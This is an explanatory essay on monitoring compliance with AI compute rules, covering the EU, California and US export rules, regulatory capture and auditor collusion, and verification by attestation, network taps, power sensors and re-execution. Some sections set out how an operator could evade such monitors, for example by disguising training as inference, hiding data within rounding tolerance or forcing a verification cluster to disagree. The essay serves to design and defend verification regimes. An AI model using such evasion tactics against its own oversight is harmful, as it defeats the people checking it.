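# Who should monitor compliance with AI compute rules: automated systems, private firms or government agencies

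## What would a compute auditor have to check?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A compute rule is a law or treaty term that limits the possession or use of large amounts of compute, or attaches duties to it. The monitor is the person, organisation or machine that collects and judges the evidence on whether a company or state, called the audited party, keeps such a rule.

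### Why count chips?

Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. The other inputs to training a model are harder to track, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and electricity has many other uses. The largest AI projects need thousands of chips for months at a time, at a cost of billions of dollars. For these reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme on accounting for compute rather than power or algorithms.

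Chips in such numbers are also hard to hide. Wasil and colleagues note that they give off heat that infrared satellite images can pick up, draw power from the grid, and leave customs records when they cross a border. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. This is partly because the supply chain is so narrow, with few companies able to make the chips, and partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many buildings, which a search for one enormous building could miss.

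A FLOP count is only a stand-in for what lawmakers care about, which is what a model can do. Baker and colleagues note that a monitor might prove beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, and the model might still be dangerous. An auditor checks whether the audited party complied with the threshold and leaves the choice of threshold to whoever writes the rule.

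### The rules in force, and the ones proposed

The European Union's AI Act uses compute as a trigger for extra duties. Under the text in force since July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so classed as having "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also place a model in this class by its own decision, and it can change the threshold. The developer counts the compute itself and must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has, though it may argue that its model does not belong in the class, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and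 that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but it has not changed. The July 2026 amendments did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run has ended. Anyone who has begun training such a model falls under the law, but most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Those developers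 must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, and they face civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns.

Export controls apply to chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing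 performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The unit measures hardware speed, not the size of any training run. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control also applies when a data centre changes what it does with chips it already has. This is harder to check, because a new customer contract can trigger the control without any chip moving. BIS relies on paperwork for evidence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses to provide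 that information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

These rules in the EU, California and US export law rely on what companies report about themselves and the records they keep about their customers. None of them requires continuous surveillance of compute.

That may change in the United States, where the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law when Eastland reported the deal in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The same week Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the US, companies that specialise in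 renting out AI chips, to adopt software that can track where its processors are, as a condition of business that no statute compels.

Caps and pauses exist only as proposals. Wasil and colleagues consider treaties that would forbid training runs above a set size, or data centres above a set capacity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects advanced AI built under present conditions to kill everyone, and its *Summary* discusses how states could verify an agreement to halt or limit development. Milder proposals come from inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace, with third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

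What an auditor has to check depends heavily on the kind of rule. A developer that crosses a reporting threshold has to submit some documents and has limited reason to hide, whereas exceeding a cap is itself a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centres if there are no restrictions, but they think any that continued under a ban would probably be covert and scattered. A monitoring method that works well for a few large data centres may be almost useless for detecting covert, scattered runs.

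### A data centre with 20,000 chips

Suppose the law requires operators to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a data centre has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Real workloads never reach the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so assume 40% utilisation. The whole site would then need about 145 days to reach the threshold.

- Speed of the site: 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second
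- Time to the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The run would take about 289 days if the operator gave it only half the chips. The whole site would reach the EU's figure of 10^25 operations in just over two weeks.

At 40% utilisation, the 10^26 FLOP threshold equals about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The site supplies about 175 million chip-hours a year, so one run at the threshold uses about 40% of its annual output. That much use would be hard to hide in a single building if an auditor were counting chip-hours.

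The export rule applies at a smaller scale. A group of 750 chips like these would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so an auditor enforcing the export rule would have to check groups that an auditor looking for large training runs could ignore.

### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues say a monitor has to establish that the declared uses of compute comply with the rule and that there are no undeclared uses. For the first, the monitor has to check that models and outputs came from the declared process and that they have the properties the rule demands. For the second, it has to check that all computing time at known data centres is accounted for and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

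Suppose the operator of the example site declares one training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP over the year, well under the threshold, and says the chips spent the rest of the time on inference, which means running a finished model, in this case to answer customers' queries. The auditor first has to check whether the declared run was what the operator claims. One option is re-execution, which means running part of the declared work again on trusted chips to see whether the results match.

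The auditor would also have to check the chip-hours outside the declared run. That run accounts for about 42 million, which leaves 133 million that supposedly went to inference. This is almost enough for two secret runs of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator keep a register of what its chips did and that the monitor verify enough of the entries to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. In this case, the auditor would have to confirm about 64 million of the 133 million to rule out a separate run above the threshold.

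The auditor has more to check if the law counts later training of the same model, as California's does. The operator then needs only another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 28 million chip-hours, to push its declared model over the threshold. To rule that out, the auditor must confirm that about 106 million of the 133 million chip-hours declared as inference, or roughly four-fifths, were really used for it. A small difference in how the rule defines a training run therefore increases the auditor's workload by more than half. All of these figures assume that a cheating operator gets no more than 40% of the chips' peak performance, and one that got more would need fewer hours.

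None of this would reveal an undeclared site. Four undeclared buildings with 5,000 chips each would have the same capacity as the declared one, and if their owner could link them efficiently, they would reach the threshold in the same 145 days. The declared site's logs would be accurate and complete but contain no trace of the violation. To detect it, the monitor would need other evidence, such as chip sales records, power data or accounts from people who worked there.

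An operator that wants to cheat will look for whichever of the four checks is least likely to catch it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check, though a cheat might also combine several small violations, taking some unexplained hours at the declared site and some at a hidden one. They limit their scheme to thousands of chips running for months. Below that scale, violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise by sampling, and monitors would have to intrude on much smaller users.

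### Audit, inspection and monitoring

Periodic audits, inspections and continuous monitoring are different activities, though people use the terms loosely. A periodic audit examines the records of a past period, usually on a known schedule. An inspection is a visit to count chips, look for tampering and talk to staff. A challenge inspection is one the monitor makes at short notice because it suspects a violation. In continuous monitoring, instruments or software record activity without a break.

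The methods differ most obviously in timing. If the example site starts an undeclared run the day after its annual audit, the run reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 145, 220 days before the next audit. The auditor may well discover the violation, but by then the model will have existed for about seven months. Continuous monitoring could flag the run while it was still under way. Inspections fall somewhere in between, but simply counting chips would not reveal the run, because 20,000 chips in their racks look the same whatever they are computing.

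The draft of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the mechanisms that the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the operator can move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound for inventories, because smuggled chips are portable. MIRI's proposal instead addresses this problem by having inspectors count the chips and then leave cameras behind.

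### Who could do it?

Each of these activities has three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Developing the method includes deciding what counts as one training run and how many unexplained chip-hours are tolerable. Suppose a power meter at the example site shows higher consumption in March than the operator's log implies. The cause could be a hidden training run, a faulty meter or badly written software, and nobody could tell which from the reading alone. Different bodies could handle different stages. For example, an agency could write the method, sensors could collect the readings and a private firm could judge them. A proposal to put "AI" or "auditors" in charge is therefore incomplete until it specifies which stages they would handle.

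Baker and colleagues leave the choice of monitor open. Their verifier can be a government body or a third party, and they examine procedures without deciding which organisations should carry them out. There are three broad candidates:

- Automated systems are devices and software that record what chips do and compare it with what the operator declared. They could include AI models that read the logs.
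- Private firms include auditors whom the audited party pays, cloud providers that rent out chips, and the companies that design and sell them.
- Government agencies include national regulators such as BIS, and inspectorates that states set up by treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with nuclear non-proliferation agreements, is the usual model for the latter.

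## What makes an auditor impartial, and when can one be bought?

An impartial auditor would reach the same finding on the same facts no matter who was being audited. Nobody can observe this directly, because two companies rarely present an auditor with the same facts. But outsiders can check whether an auditor has the properties that make impartial findings likely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, mostly in the United States, and defined four such properties: independence, competence, access to evidence, and resources (called capacity here). A compute monitor also needs accuracy, confidentiality and accountability.

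### Seven yardsticks

Each property becomes a question about a particular monitor, in this case one assigned to the data centre with 20,000 chips.

| Yardstick | What to ask about the monitor |
|---|---|
| Independence | Does the operator choose it, pay it, command it or offer its staff their next jobs? |
| Competence | Can its staff tell training from inference in real logs? |
| Access | Can it enter the building, read the original logs and re-run part of the work? |
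| Capacity | Does it have the people and computers to check tens of millions of chip-hours? |
| Accuracy | What are its miss rate and false-alarm rate on test cases with known answers? |
| Confidentiality | Can it keep the operator's models and its customers' data secret? |
| Accountability | Who can overturn its findings, and what happens to it if they are wrong? |

A definition of impartiality should include confidentiality and accountability. An operator will fight to keep out a monitor that might leak its secrets, so weak confidentiality tends to limit what the monitor can inspect. If nobody can review a monitor's findings, any bias in them will probably persist.

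A monitor can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Suppose a parliament appoints three professors to audit the site and pays them from public funds, but gives them no right of entry. Although they have no ties to the operator, they see only the log it sends them and can confirm little more than that the log is internally consistent. A specialist firm might have engineers who have built such data centres and permission to look at everything, but the operator pays its $2 million annual fee and can hire another firm next year.

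A national agency could have good engineers and a legal right of entry but only three inspection teams for 100 sites. If each visit takes two weeks, the teams can make about 75 visits a year, so inspectors reach each site roughly every 16 months. A forbidden run could start and finish between visits. Accuracy is a separate matter. A program that flags every site as a violator has no ties to anyone and a miss rate of zero, but its false-alarm rate of 100% makes it useless.

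Stein and colleagues describe similar trade-offs among real auditors. A company's internal auditors know the product and can see everything, but they serve private interests. Public bodies have legal mandates and work under public scrutiny, but they are slow to add staff or funding. Government-appointed auditors have a reason to do good work because the government decides whether to appoint them again, but many also sell consulting services, which creates conflicts of interest.

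In the nine cases, public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe or poorly understood, the information was sensitive, and compliance was expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of these arrangements worked, so the pattern doesn't show whether governments chose well.

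### Stigler's theory of capture

Independence is the yardstick economists have studied most. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. A government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes or fix prices. The benefits go to a few firms with a lot at stake, while the costs are spread across millions of voters who each lose too little to make it worth finding out what happened. Stigler estimated that US oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year and thought voters would have rejected them in a direct and informed vote.

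His statistical evidence was weaker than his thesis required. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He acknowledged that a similar analysis of when states began to license occupations gave weaker results. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses of his article, starting with the overclaim in its most famous line.

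Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators. He wrote that a railway commission would stop serving the railways only if its political support changed and commissioners were no longer rewarded for their services to the industry. The second condition is close to the definition of independence used here.

Compute has the structure Stigler described, with a few companies that have billions at stake and a public that will never read a chip log. But Stigler's firms wanted strict rules that kept rivals out, whereas a compute operator with a forbidden run to hide wants lax enforcement. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call pressure to weaken regulation "corrosive capture" and think it is probably now the more common kind of capture.

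### Principal, supervisor and agent

Stigler wrote mostly about political parties and legislatures. Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion has a single supervisor, so it is easier to apply to an auditor. In the model, a principal wants a job done but cannot see how capable the agent doing it is, so the principal hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent will pay the supervisor to claim to have found nothing.

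To prevent this, the principal must make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's best offer. The threat of collusion therefore costs the principal money even if nobody takes a bribe. Rewards that depend on finding evidence also make the supervisor's income uncertain, and *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a compromise between discouraging side deals and protecting a cautious supervisor from that risk. For a compute rule, the principal is the public or the treaty's members, the supervisor is the monitor, and the agent is the audited party.

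Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, applied this reasoning to shareholders, a manager and an auditor. Collusion is possible in their model because even honest auditors sometimes miss things, so a bribed auditor can pass off its silence as a mistake. A high miss rate in compute monitoring would make bribery similarly hard to detect. Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but never do. The best arrangement may be to rely on internal auditors and send in external ones at random.

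This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that external auditors never collude. The specialist firm in the example is external in the ordinary sense that it is a separate company, but its fee gives it a reason to please the operator.

### When does collusion pay?

A rough condition, simpler than any of these models, is that collusion pays when

k × G > R + p × L

- G is the audited party's gain from concealment, including any penalty it avoids.
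- k is the share of that gain it can pass to the monitor without attracting attention.
- R is the monitor's reward for honest reporting.
- p is the chance that someone exposes the deal.
- L is what the monitor loses in that case.

The left side is the largest bribe the monitor could receive, and the right side is what it would lose, on average, by accepting. Suppose the operator of the example site would gain $500 million by hiding a run and could pass a tenth of that to the monitor. The monitor earns $2 million for reporting honestly. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing $20 million.

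- Largest bribe: 0.1 × $500 million = $50 million
- Cost of accepting: $2 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $6 million

The bribe is worth more than eight times what accepting it costs the monitor. These figures are invented, but collusion would still be profitable if any one of them were halved or doubled. The next table shows how far each term would have to change, with the others fixed, before collusion stopped being profitable.

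| Term | Collusion stops paying at | Institutional changes that move it |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1.2% or less | Bans on gifts, side contracts and later jobs with the operator |
| G | $60 million or less | Lower penalties for the operator; a second monitor whose silence it would also have to buy |
| R | $46 million or more | Bounties for confirmed violations |
| p | No value: certain exposure raises the cost only to $22 million | Random repeat audits; protection for whistleblowers; records that others can reopen |
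| L | $240 million or more | Loss of licence; personal liability; a large deposit that the monitor forfeits |

Most of these single changes look unrealistic, since few audit firms could pay $240 million and no agency is likely to offer a $46 million bounty. Moderate changes to several terms at once work better. If k fell to 5%, p rose to 50% and L rose to $60 million, the largest bribe would be $25 million and accepting it would cost the auditor $32 million.

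Kofman and Lawarree found that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. If lawmakers added $300 million to the operator's fine, the monitor's silence would be worth $800 million to the operator instead of $500 million. The largest bribe would rise to $80 million, and L would have to reach $390 million to outweigh it. The larger fine could still be worthwhile, because it deters an operator that expects someone other than the monitor to catch it. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont respond to the risk of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake in regulation, which in the condition above means lowering G.

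Raising R is also expensive, because the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both for refusing bribes. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) weigh this expense against the weaker deterrence that results from tolerating some collusion. In Khalil and Lawarree's (2006) model, the principal cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits, and an easily compromised auditor can be completely useless even when sanctions for fraud are very stiff.

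The condition also treats k as fixed, whereas *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* concludes that the cost of making a side deal depends on the stakes. And it assumes that the monitor finds a violation and then decides whether to report it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. A compute monitor that took such a deal would leave the camera footage unwatched and never write a false report, so p would probably be lower.

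### Capture without a bribe

The prospect of repeat business can influence an auditor as a bribe would. Suppose the specialist firm expects to earn its $2 million fee every year for ten more years, and an adverse finding would end the relationship. Honest reporting then brings in $2 million and loses $20 million, so R is minus $18 million. With p and L as before, the right side of the condition is minus $14 million, and the firm gains by staying silent even if the operator offers nothing. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the audited party to be lenient for this reason.

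An inspector who hopes to work for an AI company also has a reason not to make enemies there, even if no one has promised anything. Stigler guessed that leading legislators receive much of their reward outside politics, for example when companies give business to their law firms. Moss and Carpenter think that explicit purchases of influence are the exception in the United States and that unspoken exchanges, through campaign contributions or later jobs, are almost certainly more typical.

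An auditor can also lose its impartiality by coming to share the industry's outlook. James Kwak's chapter in Moss and Carpenter's book describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to believe that the industry's agenda is the best way to serve the public. Monitors in this position think they are reporting honestly, so penalties for dishonesty will not change their behaviour. Kwak's remedies include appointing devil's advocates inside the agency and seeking out independent experts from varied backgrounds. Such experts could be hard to find for compute, because many of the people who understand large training runs learned about them at the companies that a monitor would audit.

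A monitor may also depend on the audited party for information. At the example site, the operator's own engineers are best placed to explain an odd power reading, and an agency that cannot test their explanation may have little choice but to accept it. A related result in Laffont and Tirole's model is that interest groups have more power when they benefit from inefficient regulation, where inefficiency means a wide gap between what the industry and the legislature know. Access and competence therefore protect independence, because a monitor that can re-run the work needs fewer explanations from the operator.

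### Who takes the bribe when the monitor is software?

R and L don't apply to a program that compares logs with power readings, because it can't be paid, fired or imprisoned. They apply to the people who write the program, update it, set its alarm thresholds and read its alerts. Suppose one engineer can change the program so that it ignores a hidden run. She gets no reward for refusing, and if she agrees, she has a 50% chance of being exposed and losing $5 million. Any bribe above $2.5 million, or half a percent of the operator's gain, would leave her better off on average.

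Requiring three engineers to approve every update would triple the cost of bribery to $7.5 million, if all three face the same risks. That is still far below the $50 million the operator can offer. The rule helps more if some engineers would refuse any bribe, like the honest auditors in Kofman and Lawarree's 1996 model. If half would refuse, and the three are chosen at random, the chance that all three can be bribed is one in eight. The operator also has to approach them without knowing who would refuse.

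A corrupt software update could hide violations at every site that uses the program, whereas a corrupt inspector can hide them only at the sites she visits. But a program is easier to examine than an inspector's motives. Outsiders can compare the installed version with the approved one, and if the altered code survives, it is evidence of the deal. This raises p only if someone outside the team has the right to examine the program.

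### Is capture as common as people say?

Showing that collusion would be profitable does not show that it happens. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, often after finding only a motive. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. Scholars have since quoted him as proof that it did, but the letter records only one interested observer's prediction.

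In the book, David Moss and Jonathan Decker also re-examine the Federal Radio Commission's well-known refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. They found essentially no evidence for the usual explanation, that established broadcasters wanted to keep out competitors. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners and manufacturers, so the broadcasters had little need to exert improper influence. Nolan McCarty's chapter adds that in a complex field, even regulators who are trying to serve the public have to get specialised information from industry, and their decisions may look friendly to it as a result. So a compute monitor that accepted most of an operator's explanations would not necessarily be captured.

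Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when it makes a regulation worse than nothing, and weak when the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that strong capture is quite rare. For example, if a rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 40, capture that destroys 30 of the benefit is weak, because the rule still yields a net gain of 30 and is worth keeping and repairing. Capture that destroys 70 is strong, because it leaves a net loss of 10.

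Their optimism may not apply to compute, for two reasons. First, they credit courts, the press and public comment on draft rules with much of American agencies' resistance to capture, but a monitor that handles trade secrets or classified data would do much of its work out of sight of all three. Second, capture at a single site may do more harm. A food inspector who ignores one dirty kitchen still protects people by inspecting the others. But if a compute cap is meant to stop anyone from training a particular kind of model, one concealed run could destroy most of the benefit, even if the monitor was honest about every other site.

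## What can automated monitoring detect on its own?

A monitor could gather evidence from a data centre automatically in four ways. The chips could issue signed statements about the software they run (attestation). Network taps could record the data moving between machines. Power meters and other analog sensors could measure the physical effects of computing. The monitor could also rerun a sample of the declared work (re-execution).

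Baker and colleagues sort these methods into three technical "layers": security features in the chips, network taps, and analog sensors combined with re-execution. Three more layers depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. A full version of any layer could in principle check for every kind of violation alone, so a violator would have to get past all six. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible defence against every evasion tactic they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers could be used sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state that relies on a few loyal people and watches them closely.

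### Attestation

A chip that supports attestation contains a private key, a secret number that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the chip starts up, a feature called secure boot checks that its system software carries an approved signature and refuses to run anything else. The approved software can then log what the chip does and sign the log with the key. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the key produced the log, and that nobody has altered it since.

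Baker and colleagues propose using such signatures for "workload certificates", which would record, for example, that a chip trained a particular model with particular code and data. At the site with 20,000 chips, certificates could show which chips worked on the declared run and what the rest were doing. Every other technical method relies on inference from outside the chip, so attestation could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

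The certificates would also have to cover all of an operator's computing work. Otherwise, the operator could certify its permitted work and run forbidden work without a certificate. To prevent this, secure boot would have to stay on permanently and make logging compulsory. The logging software would also have to recognise a model or dataset the operator had disguised, a problem nobody has fully solved.

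Attestation requires trust in whoever designed the chip, made it and wrote its system software, and some protection against whoever physically holds it. Researchers with physical access have defeated the security features of current chips, sometimes working alone on small budgets. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips will be robust enough. A hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and they estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

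### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fibre, it can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together so that the light splits between them. Deciding where to put the taps is harder, and *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Naci Cankaya, 2026) compares the options for an AI data centre.

Taps on the cables that connect the building to the outside world would record customers' prompts, the model's answers, and the instructions that engineers send in. Cankaya estimates that these taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, because there is relatively little traffic to record. Taps between the chips would give better evidence of a hidden training run, because they would record the intermediate results that chips exchange during training. The monitor would probably have to sample this much larger volume of traffic,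 at a cost of roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's price. These taps would also miss anything that stays within a smaller group of chips. Inside a rack, the cables are often copper, which a passive splitter cannot tap. Cankaya expects that equipment for tapping copper would require cooperation from manufacturers of switches or signal boosters, and at least a year of preparation.

The tap can send the monitor a hash of the traffic instead of a full copy. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data change. The operator keeps the data. If the monitor later asks to check a particular hash, the operator has to produce data that match it, so it cannot substitute a more innocent-looking version.

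A matching hash proves that those data crossed that cable, but re-execution is needed to check that they came from the computation the operator declared. The hash is of little use if the data are encrypted and the operator will not share the key. The monitor must also trust that no unrecorded connection bypasses the cables and that little information leaks out by other routes, such as radio signals or the timing of messages.

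Much of the hardware already exists. The German stock exchange used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, and about 100 American telecoms providers use a tapping device for lawful interception. But the people who rely on these taps do not usually suspect the manufacturer of working for a hostile government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap for rivals who each distrust the other's chips.

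### Analog sensors

Chips built around the same processor as Nvidia's H100 draw up to 700 watts each, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). If the example site used such chips, they would draw 14 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling and other equipment. A power reading near 14 megawatts would be inconsistent with a log that listed half the chips as idle.

A cheat would be unlikely to leave such an obvious gap and would instead claim that the chips were answering customers' queries. A simple power meter cannot show whose work a chip is doing, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the declared work should have taken that many chips that long, whether it should have used that much power, and whether the detailed pattern of power use fits.

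The answers depend on how efficiently the operator uses its chips. The example assumes 40% of peak speed, but Baker and colleagues note that training commonly achieves about 50%. If the monitor assumes 40% and the operator achieves 50%, work that appears to need all 20,000 chips needs only 16,000, and the other 4,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months. If the monitor assumes 50% and an honest operator achieves 40%, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest giving operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, though a government might object to helping a rival's companies run their chips better.

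Scher and Thiergart think that classifying a chip's activity from power use alone would probably be difficult if a state tried to disguise that activity. Richer data has allowed some progress. In a demonstration that Cankaya describes, Hausenloy and Li used an AI model to read records of power, memory, temperature and chip activity, classify workloads as training or inference, and estimate the size of the model being trained or run. It is still unclear whether such a system would work against an operator trying to fool it.

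Analog sensors require less trust in chip makers than attestation does. Whoever relies on them still has to know that the operator has not tampered with the meters, run a hidden power cable or switched on an unmetered generator. Greater accuracy also costs more. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, but measuring each chip precisely may require a device between every chip and its power supply.

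### Re-executing a sample

During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The operator could give the monitor hashes of these checkpoints as the run proceeds. The monitor could later pick a random segment of the run, load the checkpoint from the start of that segment onto trusted chips, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. It can check inference in a similar way by rerunning a customer's query.

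Recomputed results may differ slightly from the originals even if everyone is honest, because computers round off numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts a computed result that falls within a set tolerance, though it uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the records. A cheat can hide some information within that tolerance and blame rounding if the monitor notices. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to remove much of the tolerance by simulating the original chips in software to predict how they round. Cankaya has done this for a model with four billion parameters, but describes the software as an unoptimised proof of concept.

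The monitor can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction p of the declared work is false, and a check always exposes false work when it lands on it, the chance that n random checks find at least one problem is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the operator disguised a run of 10^26 FLOP as inference, about 40% of the example site's annual chip-hours would be false, and ten random checks would have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. If only 1% of the work were false, the monitor would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding any of it, and at 0.1% it would need about 3,000. The number of checks needed for a given share of false work doesn't depend on the site's size, so larger data centres need a smaller fraction of their work checked.

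The monitor would have to sample by chip-hour to get these results. If it picked log entries at random, the operator could list a forbidden run as one entry among millions of small queries, and the monitor would probably never select it. The operator might also forge records that pass the check for work it never did. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems. Re-execution also cannot show that the chips did only the declared work.

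The trusted chips have to handle the operator's models and its customers' data, which are difficult to keep confidential. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that the monitor supplies and protects from tampering, inside a room where the operator controls what information leaves. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could avoid the need for such a room. These proofs are slow to produce. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. But Cankaya calculates that with random sampling, 100 chips could produce enough proofs each day to check a fleet of 200,000 chips running a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, the monitor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's inference broke the rules. Reproducing the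 exact rounding of real AI chips inside such a proof is still an open problem.

### Cankaya's design for rivals

All four methods require somebody to trust a piece of equipment, which is a problem if the parties are rivals such as the United States and China. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals can both trust, and Cankaya says they have failed at anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

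The proposed system, which could be added to existing data centres, works as follows:

1. Taps calculate hashes of all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. The operator stores the traffic itself.
2. The taps send the hashes to the monitor. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the taps send, so it can confirm that they are sending nothing else.
3. The monitor selects some hashes at random and sends its selection down a one-way link to an isolated computing area inside the data centre.
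4. The operator supplies the matching data. At least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, independently re-execute the work and check it against the rules.
5. The clusters compare their conclusions, and a result leaves the area only if they agree.

Both sides need to inspect only the simple optical parts that split light or force it to travel one way. To get a false all-clear, the operator would have to corrupt its own cluster, the monitor's and the third party's. The clusters would need different hardware and software, because a flaw in all three could defeat the comparison.

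However, an operator caught in a violation could exploit the agreement rule by making its own cluster disagree, so that the system reports a disagreement instead of a violation. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, but Cankaya treats how to conduct it as a partly political question outside the paper's scope. Deliberate disagreements could also leak secrets to the monitor very slowly, at one bit each, so the two sides would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

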